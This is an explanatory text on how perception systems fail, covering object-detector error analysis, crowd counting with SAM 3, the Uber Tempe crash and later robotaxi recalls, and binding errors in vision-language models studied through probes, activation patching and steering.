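An older tool for COCO kept each correction in place while making the next, so that the gains added up to 100. Bolya and colleagues show that this exaggerates the gain from the last correction. To see why using precision alone, suppose a detector outputs 60 correct boxes, 20 duplicates and 20 background boxes, so its precision is 60/100, or 0.60. Deleting the duplicates raises it to 60/80, or 0.75, a gain of 0.15. Deleting the background boxes next raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. Reversing the order swaps the gains, although there are 20 boxes of each kind. Applying each correction separately to the original output gives both a gain of 0.15.

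This fairness means that the gains no longer add up to the full shortfall. In the example, they sum to 0.30, while the detector is 0.40 short of perfect. The remaining 0.10 appears only when someone corrects both types, so it can't be assigned to either one. On COCO, the widely used detector Mask R-CNN has an AP of 61.7, which is 38.3 points short of perfect. Its six gains sum to 22.0, so over two fifths of the shortfall can't be assigned to any single type. The gains are therefore useful for ranking the types, but not for predicting the effect of correcting several at once.

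TIDE needs only the detector's output file and the ground truth, so it works on any detector, but this is also its main weakness for crowds. In the example with boxes A to D and a threshold of 0.5, TIDE would classify the person on the right as missed, as if the network had never proposed a box there. An engineer might then retrain the network when the fault lay in the NMS threshold. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer has to look at the candidates before suppression, as Zhou and Jia did. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) makes the related criticism that most of TIDE's localisation errors come from the part of the detector that classifies boxes rather than the part that places them.

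Duplicate errors are easier to trace. Of the detectors that Bolya and colleagues compared, FCOS had the most because it used an NMS threshold of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5. Correcting Mask R-CNN's duplicates raised its score by only 0.2 points, but people in COCO seldom overlap enough for the threshold to matter, so the small gain doesn't show that duplicates are harmless in crowds.

Some apparent detection errors come from mistakes in the ground truth. Bad annotations caused 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors and 30 of its 100 most confident localisation errors. Some of these annotations were of groups that should have been marked as crowds.

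### Promptable segmentation models

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer kind of model from Meta. The user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model outputs a mask, the exact set of pixels, for each matching object. Masks avoid one problem with boxes, since two people whose boxes overlap heavily may share no visible pixels. But SAM 3 also depends on object queries, because it finds objects with a DETR-style detector. It multiplies each query's score by a *presence score*, the probability that the image contains the named thing.

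SAM 3 seems to separate objects well when they stand apart. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested it on clean grids of objects. On object types chosen because SAM 3 could recognise them, it gave the exact count in 90 per cent of images with 12 objects and 83 per cent with 30. Grounding DINO, a box detector that also takes text, fell from 85 to 40 per cent. On unselected types, most of SAM 3's errors were counts of zero. A low presence score could cause this, because it lowers every object's score at once, but so could low scores from the individual queries. *TAG* (2026) also found that SAM 3 mostly fails on whole objects. In one image, it outlined a cushion almost perfectly but labelled it a pillow.

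Dense crowds cause a different failure. *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (2026) compared three methods of counting people on 148 video frames of pilgrims in Mecca. One uses SAM 3, one uses the box detector YOLO-World, and the third, APGCC, marks each head with a point. The table gives each method's average error in the count.

| Counter | Sparse frames | Medium frames | Dense frames (300 to 1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
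| SAM 3 | 16.4 | 62.1 | 308.1 |
| YOLO-World | 30.3 | 100.2 | 304.8 |
| APGCC | 135.8 | 184.3 | 114.9 |

The study attributes APGCC's advantage to SAM 3's masks merging when people hide most of one another, while heads usually remain visible. That is plausible, but the advantage may be partly luck. Across all the frames, APGCC counted about twice as many people as there were, and a tendency to overcount can offset the people it misses in a dense crowd. SAM 3's training data may also encourage merging, since its annotators could draw a single "group" mask around small objects that were hard to separate. In video, SAM 3 must also match masks from one frame to the next, which is ambiguous in a crowd.

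A limited number of queries or a coarse internal grid could produce the same undercount in such models. *CountGD++* (2025) describes a counting model with 900 queries that, in very dense images, draws one box around several neighbouring objects or misses large numbers of them. *RECOUNT* (2026) explains that a typical network reduces an image 512 pixels wide to a grid of 32 × 32 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. If several small objects fall in one cell, their features blend and no later step can fully separate them. *Human3R* (2025), which reconstructs people in 3D, has the same problem when several heads share a cell.

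Both counting models improve when they process a dense image in enlarged crops. Enlarged crops reduce the number of objects per pass and give each object more cells, so the improvement doesn't show which limit caused the undercount. Enlarging the whole image without cropping would change only the number of cells per object. If the undercount remained, the number of queries would be the more likely cause.

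## The 2018 Tempe crash and later robotaxi recalls

Besides detecting objects, a self-driving car has to predict where each one will be a few seconds later. It may base that prediction partly on the object's class, so labeling a person incorrectly can make the car predict the wrong position for them.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber, the ride-hailing company, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data on what its software had detected and predicted. Few failures of a perception system have such a detailed public record. The timeline of detections and predictions appears in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation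 Report* and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### From detection to a predicted path

Uber's software worked in six steps.

1. It detected objects with eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.
2. It tracked each object and calculated its speed and heading. The object's earlier positions formed its *tracking history*.
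3. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
4. It assigned a goal that depended on the class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane.
5. It predicted several possible paths from the goal and the tracking history.
6. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, it changed the car's speed or steering.

The software was built on the assumption that a street divides into separate objects, each of which stays in one class. When an object's label did change, the software ignored the object's tracking history in its next prediction.

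This matters because one position doesn't reveal any movement. If $p_t$ is an object's position now and $p_{t-\Delta}$ its position a moment earlier, the simplest prediction for $\tau$ seconds ahead is

$$\hat p_{t+\tau} = p_t + \tau\,\frac{p_t - p_{t-\Delta}}{\Delta}.$$

Without an object's earlier position, software cannot calculate its velocity and predict where it will go. When an object's label changed, Uber's software usually treated the object as standing still. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.6 metres, about the width of a traffic lane, in 2.6 seconds. A person who seems to be standing safely in the next lane can therefore be in front of the car when it arrives.

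Two other rules affected the outcome. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's observed velocity that they would cross, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian.

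### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman. The table shows how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go. All labels after the first came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
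| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other ("unknown" in the earlier report) | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software first detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

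### How much the lost history explains

The record supports the explanation that label changes hid the woman's movement by repeatedly erasing her tracking history for the period from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, when the label changed several times. But the label also stayed the same for two periods of at least a second. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds it was "other", and the software treated her as static because of its rule for that class. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds it was "bicycle". For most of that time the software had a new tracking history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a cyclist normally would.

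Keeping the history might therefore not have been enough, because the software would also have had to give more weight to her sideways movement than to the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle. A stable, correct label might have helped more, because the rules allowed the software to predict a crossing from a pedestrian's velocity.

The NTSB wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This doesn't fit well with the rules described in the same report, in which the software labels an object first and then assigns it a goal, and the crosswalk affects the goal. Either her location also affected the label in a way the report leaves out, or the NTSB's sentence combines two separate faults.

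Neither report explains why the lidar's labels kept changing. A person walking beside a bicycle is a composite object, like the loaded car transporter in the first section, and Uber's list of classes had no entry for the pair. The missing class may well have caused some of the changes, but this is an interpretation, not an NTSB finding.

The rules and the table are also inconsistent on one point. According to the NTSB, when the software newly labelled an object in a traffic lane as a bicycle, it assigned the object the goal of following that lane, even without a history. But the software predicted a static path when it first applied the label, 2.6 seconds before impact, and assigned a goal immediately when it applied the label again at 1.2 seconds. The actual program was probably more complicated than the published rules, and the NTSB acknowledges that path prediction relied on factors not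 in its table.

### What the braking rules contributed

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration (*jerk*) faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If the hazard remained after that, the car braked hard only if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. It did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

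The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules mattered. With speed $v$, maximum deceleration $a$ and maximum jerk $J$, the brakes need $t_r = a/J$ seconds to reach full strength, and the car stops in a distance of

$$d = v t_r - \frac{J t_r^3}{6} + \frac{(v - J t_r^2/2)^2}{2a}.$$

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and moving at 19.9 m/s. With Uber's limits, $t_r$ is 1.4 seconds and $d$ is about 42 metres. If the software had predicted the woman's path at that moment, it could have stopped the car without entering its emergency mode.

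The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking immediately, with the same limits and no delay in the brakes, it would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. The one-second delay by itself contributed less to the crash than the late prediction, because the old jerk limit would have kept the braking weak even without the delay.

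The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo specified the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at the time. The result suggests a simpler system could have prevented the death, but it doesn't show which of Uber's stages was at fault, because Volvo's system replaced detection, prediction and braking together.

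### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 5 seconds, starting 6 seconds before the impact. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.

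The safety driver would probably have had time to react. In a police test four days later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres) away, although the officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for. The pedestrian appears on the car's video only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than the video suggests.

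The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent them from becoming complacent about the automation. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

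Uber had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for the risks of road testing. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos of the operators. It also knew that people jaywalked. It trained operators with dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

The NTSB did not include the unstable label or the lost history in its statement of probable cause or among the contributing factors. In a separate finding, it described the software's failure to classify the woman as a limitation whose risk Uber did not manage adequately. The NTSB expected experimental software to fail, so it concentrated on why nothing else prevented the collision. The probable cause doesn't explain why the software failed, which an engineer would need to know to repair it.

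### Replaying the crash in new software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with changed software. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

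At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It also predicted that she would cross the car's path and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

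The test used data from the real crash, so it did not depend on an artificial scene. Once the new software brakes, however, the car is no longer where the recorded sensors were, so an engineer has to simulate everything that follows. In this case, the initial decision to brake is enough, because a car that starts braking 4 seconds before reaching a pedestrian has plenty of time to stop at that speed.

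The replay can't show which change made the difference. Suppose the update had contained only three changes: a better classifier ($L$), a retained history ($H$) and a crossing goal ($G$). There are 2³ = 8 ways to include or omit them, and a comparison of the old and new software covers only two, the one with none of the changes and the one with all three. The collision might disappear whenever $L$ is present, only when $H$ and $G$ are both present, or only when all three are. In each case, the old version fails and the new version succeeds.

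The real update contained more than three changes, as the NTSB notes that the September version included "other changes" besides those it lists. These, or a revised way of combining the sensors, may have been decisive. Keeping the history and adding a crossing goal affect what the software predicts after it has assigned a label, so they don't explain why it now recognised the woman as a pedestrian. If the new version labelled her correctly at 4.5 seconds and kept that label, the rule about label changes would hardly have mattered, and the emergency braking rules would not have applied.

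Uber's engineers had also worked on the software for six months after the crash, which they knew in detail. They may have tuned it on the crash scene or similar ones, and the NTSB doesn't report a test on different scenes with people pushing bicycles.

Stage substitution would have been more informative. An engineer could run the old software with only the label fixed at "pedestrian", then run it with its original labels but keep the object's tracking history when the label changes. Reverting the new software's changes one at a time would provide a further check, which is important when faults interact. Neither NTSB report describes such tests.

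### One towed truck and two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards through Phoenix. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Both Waymo taxis were empty, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck for leading its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo gave more detail in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It reported that the tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle and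 stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo cars were travelling.

The pickup and the vehicle towing it formed a composite object that moved neither like two independent vehicles nor like an ordinary vehicle and trailer. The pickup did not move in the direction it faced, as an independent vehicle normally would, and it did not follow directly behind the vehicle pulling it, as a trailer does on a straight road. Waymo hasn't explained which of these assumptions led to the software's error. The emphasis on "persistent" suggests the second, because a trailer often swings out of line on a bend and then straightens, and software that predicted the same for the pickup would have predicted that the lane would clear.

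Waymo doesn't mention a changing label or a lost history in its account, so this seems to be a different fault from Uber's. It might even be the reverse, with the software keeping its prediction even though the pickup kept moving differently.

A dirty sensor or a fault in one car could explain a single crash, but the second collision makes a shared software fault much more likely, because both cars ran the same software and failed on the same object within minutes. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later and had updated the whole fleet by the time it filed the recall, for 444 vehicles, in February 2024.

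### Forgetting what is out of sight

Two later recalls more closely resemble the loss of tracking history in Tempe. In May 2025, Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, reported that a stopped or very slow car might lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox considered this highly unlikely while a car was moving.

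AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the other case, from 8 May 2026, in which a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a recall two weeks later.

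In Tempe, the software lost the woman's earlier positions when it changed her label. In the 2026 case, the car seems to have stopped following an officer's instruction when the officer disappeared from view. Waymo hasn't published a timeline of the software's internal states, so it isn't clear whether the software discarded its record of the officer or kept it but gave the empty junction more weight.

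### Closed lanes and smoke

In June 2026, Waymo recalled the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones that marked them.

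For the second group, Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning fault and the other a perception fault. An engineer would need to know which applied to each car, but the filing doesn't include this information.

A construction zone is hard to describe as a list of separate objects, though this is an interpretation and does not appear in the filing. A detector can find every cone and draw an accurate box around each, but the closure depends on how the cones are arranged. A planner that receives only the boxes will treat the cones as small obstacles with gaps wide enough for a car. The system must also represent the cones as one boundary.

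Smoke poses the opposite problem because it has no separate parts. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car encountered heavy smoke hiding a fire scene that had no cones yet. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. An employee then guided it remotely as it reversed. Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars, reporting in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It had found no other such incident. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas.

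Smoke has no definite edge for a bounding box to follow. It also hides other objects, so a system needs to represent what it cannot see too. Zoox hasn't said whether its software uses boxes to detect smoke, so the lack of a definite edge is only a possible cause.

Correct detection doesn't guarantee a safe response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, a Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026. It detected the hazard and slowed down but did not stop, so a better water detector would probably not have changed the result.

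### Faults that returned after a fix

Waymo's June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures, and it let remote staff help more. Like Uber in its replay, Waymo tested several changes together. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

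The incidents started again in the autumn. AutoSpies reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic the next day. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the state regulator as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

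Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and one over officers' signals, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 cars were recalled, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem.

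These incidents show that the June remedy was insufficient, but not which part failed. The software may still have missed some closures, or it may have recognised them and given them too little weight. The number of incidents also depends on how far the cars drove on freeways and how many closures they met, so it doesn't show whether the update reduced the risk.

NHTSA is investigating a similar problem with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 after its cars had passed buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known incidents happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Many of the cars slowed or stopped before passing the bus, which suggests that they had detected it and that at least part of the fault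 lay in a step after detection.

Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head also told companies in July 2026 to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews. According to The Next Web, the deadline was the end of that month.

### Investigating a system trained end to end

The Tempe timeline exists because Uber's software produced a label, a goal and a predicted path before it planned the car's movement. Newer systems leave more of this to networks trained as a whole. Tesla has described its driving software since 2024 as a network that turns camera images into driving commands, and Wayve, a British company, takes a similar approach. Waymo says it trains a large model end to end but keeps explicit objects and a description of the road between sensing and planning. The companies don't publish enough to show how much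 each part affects a given decision.

If a network maps images directly to steering, there may be no label to record. Engineers can train it to output labels as well, but the steering need not depend on them, so the network might output "pedestrian" and still drive on. A correct label is therefore weaker evidence that the car will respond correctly than it would have been in 2018.

Stage substitution is possible when a system keeps explicit objects, but joint training can make the result misleading. The planner has learned to work with the imperfect objects that the earlier layers produce, so it may behave oddly when given perfect ones. Two of the end-to-end models in the newspaper tests did much worse when given correct regions.

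Controlled perturbation still works on such a system. For a crash like the one in Tempe, an investigator could replay the scene with the bicycle removed and the woman unchanged, then with a crosswalk painted under her feet. If the car brakes in one version and not in another, the difference shows which property affected its decision. The edited scene has to look realistic to every sensor; otherwise, the car may be reacting to the editing.

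Much less public evidence exists on recent incidents than on the Tempe crash. The recall filings on the towed truck, the construction zones and the smoke list the affected component as the whole driving system or its software, and the companies left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported". The lack of detail probably has more to do with the procedure than with end-to-end training, since a recall filing is a short form and the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash for 20 months. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The agency's report could show whether a current system still records labels and predicted paths that outsiders can examine.

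## Vision-language models that assign features to the wrong object

If a vision-language model reports a red circle in an image of a red square and a blue circle, it has made a binding error, because it has combined features of two different objects. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the underlying difficulty the *binding problem*. A system has to register colours, shapes and positions, and also keep track of which ones belong to the same object.

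A box detector can keep an object's features together because each box or object query has its own class and position. Most vision-language models have no stage that groups the vision encoder's patches into objects, even though an object usually covers several patches. The decomposition assumption is that the network will learn to group them by itself. If it groups them badly, the model can get every colour and shape in a scene right and still describe objects that aren't there.

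### Why similar objects interfere

With a *conjunctive* code, a network has a separate vector for every combination of features, so eight colours and eight shapes require 64 vectors. With a *compositional* code, it has one vector for each colour and one for each shape, 16 in all, and adds two of them to represent an object. The compositional code needs fewer vectors, and whatever the network learns about red also applies to red objects it has never seen. But adding up the vectors for a whole scene loses the pairing:

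$$(v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}) + (v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}) = (v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}) + (v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}).$$

A network can avoid this loss by keeping a separate vector for each place in the image, as vision-language models do. Shared features can still interfere with attention, which finds an object by comparing vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the four vectors above have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, a red square has a similarity of 0.5 to a red circle and 0 to a blue circle. A search for a red square will therefore also give some weight to red circles and blue squares. With a conjunctive code, these similarities could all be 0.

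In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and inspect, uses a compositional or a conjunctive code. The similarities between its internal vectors for 16 coloured letters correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. When the model searched a crowded image for one coloured letter, its attention went mainly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape.

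### Search, description and counting

People also make binding errors when they see a scene only briefly. With more time, they avoid most of these errors by attending to objects one at a time. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave tests from psychology to four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and found limits like those of people who don't have time to attend to each object.

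In one test, the models had to determine whether a particular object was present among up to 50 others. They always found a green circle among red circles, however many there were. A green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder to find, because it shares a feature with every other letter. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The number of objects alone therefore doesn't explain the errors. The results were similar with spheres and cubes, though telling small letters apart may have added to the difficulty.

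In another test, models had to describe every object in a scene. The researchers counted *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. Models made more errors on scenes with more triplets. The error score also included missing objects, so it doesn't measure wrong pairings alone.

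The counting results are harder to interpret. Accuracy was high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape and lowest when all the objects looked the same. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, but mixing up the features of identical objects cannot produce a wrong pairing of colour and shape. The models also had to describe each object before giving the total, so they may have lost their place in the list when the descriptions were identical.

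Giving GPT-4V a separate image for each of three pairs of objects, instead of one image containing all three pairs, raised its success rate at listing the objects' features from 85 to 100 per cent of trials. Separate images reduce interference between the pairs, but they may also give the model a more detailed view of each object, as single regions did for olmOCR on the newspaper pages.

### Overlapping circles and crossing lines

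*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of even simpler tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap, counting how many times two lines cross, and identifying which letter of a word is circled in red. Four leading models averaged 58 per cent, and the best, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored 78 per cent.

Failure to name the circled letter in a word resembles a binding problem. The models could read the word and recognise the circle, but they often named a letter next to the circled one. Most did better when the researchers put spaces between the letters. Other errors had a different source. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five interlocking circles, it answered "5" in 99.7 per cent of cases, probably because the picture resembled the Olympic rings.

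The researchers then tested whether the vision encoders of two small open-weight models had lost the necessary detail. They used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, in this case the encoder's output. The probes were at least 99.4 per cent accurate on both overlapping circles and crossing lines. The complete models scored 73 and 84 per cent on the circles. On the lines, they scored 33 and 38 per cent, where guessing would score 33 per cent.

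Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the language model receives the information but fails to turn it into a correct answer. This is plausible, and the encoder did not discard the detail. But each probe was trained on thousands of images for one question, so the encoder may store the answer in a form that is hard to use without such training.

Newer models have largely solved BlindTest. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports scores of about 97 per cent for three of its Qwen3.5 models, compared with 85.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.5 for the older Qwen3-VL-235B and 75.8 for GPT-5-mini. All of these models date from February 2026 or earlier, so the strongest current models may do better.

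A model that scores 97 per cent on BlindTest can still fail at other basic visual tasks. None of the same three Qwen3.5 models scores above 45 per cent on BabyVision, another visual test. BlindTest images are also easy to generate by program, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. Most BlindTest questions are about contact, crossings and numbers, so a high score is weak evidence that a model pairs colours with the right shapes.

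### An index of positions inside the model

Explaining a binding error requires knowing how a model keeps an object's features together when it succeeds. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, investigated this in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it an image of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, such as "This is an image with a red square and a". The model had to complete the caption by describing the remaining object.

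Assouel and colleagues examined the model's internal activity at the last word of the caption. In layers 19 and 20, the activity varied mainly with the missing object's position, whatever the object was. In layers 23 to 27, it varied mainly with the object's colour and shape. The model seemed to locate the object and then use its position to look up its features. Assouel and colleagues call these internal markers of position *position IDs*.

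A pattern in the activity doesn't prove that the model uses it, so they used *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Suppose the image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. The caption already mentions the square, so the next word should be "blue", describing the circle. A second image swaps the two objects, so the unmentioned circle is on the left.

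The researchers ran the model on the second image, copied the output of one attention head (one of the many units in each layer that carry out attention in parallel), and inserted it into the run on the first image. If the head carries the features of the missing object, the answer remains "blue", because the missing object is a blue circle in both runs. If the head carries its position, the model retrieves the features from the left side of the first image and answers "red". Heads with this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21.

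For another test, the second image had a new object, say a green triangle, in the blue circle's place. Copying a position now changes nothing, while copying features makes the model answer "green". The heads with this effect were mostly in layers 21 to 27. Together with tests on the earlier words of the caption, these results suggest three stages:

1. In layers up to about 17, the model matches each object in the caption to the image and retrieves its position.
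2. In layers 18 to 21, it uses those positions to work out the position of the next object to describe.
3. In layers 21 to 27, it attends to the patches at that position and retrieves their colour and shape.

The researchers also tested whether the index is independent of content, that is, whether the marker for a position is the same whatever object is there. An attention head chooses patches by comparing what it is searching for with a vector for each patch, called a *key*. If $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the keys at positions $A$ and $B$, the average difference over many images is

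$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}[k_B - k_A].$$

The objects differ from image to image, so their colours and shapes largely cancel out, leaving the difference in position. The researchers added $D_{A \to B}$ to the keys at $A$ and subtracted it from the keys at $B$, which should exchange the two position IDs without changing any features. They then asked the model for the colour of the object at $A$. When they made the change in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the colour of the object at $B$ in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. The change was far less effective in earlier layers.

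The researchers predicted a specific wrong answer and the model gave it almost every time, which is unusually direct evidence for a mechanism inside an end-to-end model.

### Errors that start with a weak position signal

Assouel and colleagues then varied whether the objects in an image shared many features or few to none. A 3 × 3 grid, for instance, contained either nine objects with nine colours and nine shapes, or every combination of three colours and three shapes. The position signal was weaker when the objects shared many features.

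To test whether this caused errors, they replaced the activity at the last word in layer 18 with the average activity from images that had more distinct objects and the missing object in the same place. The table gives the percentage of missing objects that the model described correctly.

| Grid | Few or no shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
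| 3 × 3 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 4 × 4 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Much like stage substitution, it supplies a cleaner signal for the correct position and leaves the later layers to retrieve the features. The recovery shows that bad position signals cause some of the errors, but the proportion is less certain because the model also failed on 21 per cent of the 4 × 4 grids with more distinct objects. The replacement might help there too, in which case part of the gain is unrelated to shared features. The remaining errors could come from the retrieval stage, or the replacement at one layer may only partly restore the signal.

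Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the position signal. One possible cause is confusion in the matching stage. If the model partly matches the caption's red square to a red circle, its record of which places the caption has already covered will be imprecise.

### Similar concept vectors and wrong answers

Interference between similar objects should also be measurable. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (February 2026), Savietto, Campbell and colleagues used *concept vectors*, which are directions in a network's internal activity that stand for a concept such as "red" or "red square". To compute each vector, they averaged the activity for many images of the concept, subtracted the average for all images, and scaled the result to length 1.

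They checked these vectors by *steering*, which changes the internal activity to replace one concept with another. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the vectors for red and blue, and $h$ is the activity for one patch, the new activity is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B.$$

This removes however much red the patch contains and adds the same amount of blue. After the change, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose in a photograph as blue. The researchers also trained probes to detect each concept and steered with the directions the probes learned. The table gives the percentage of successful changes.

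| Change | Source of the vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, in photographs | Average | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Colour, in photographs | Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Colour and shape, in drawings | Average | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |
| Colour and shape, in drawings | Probe | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

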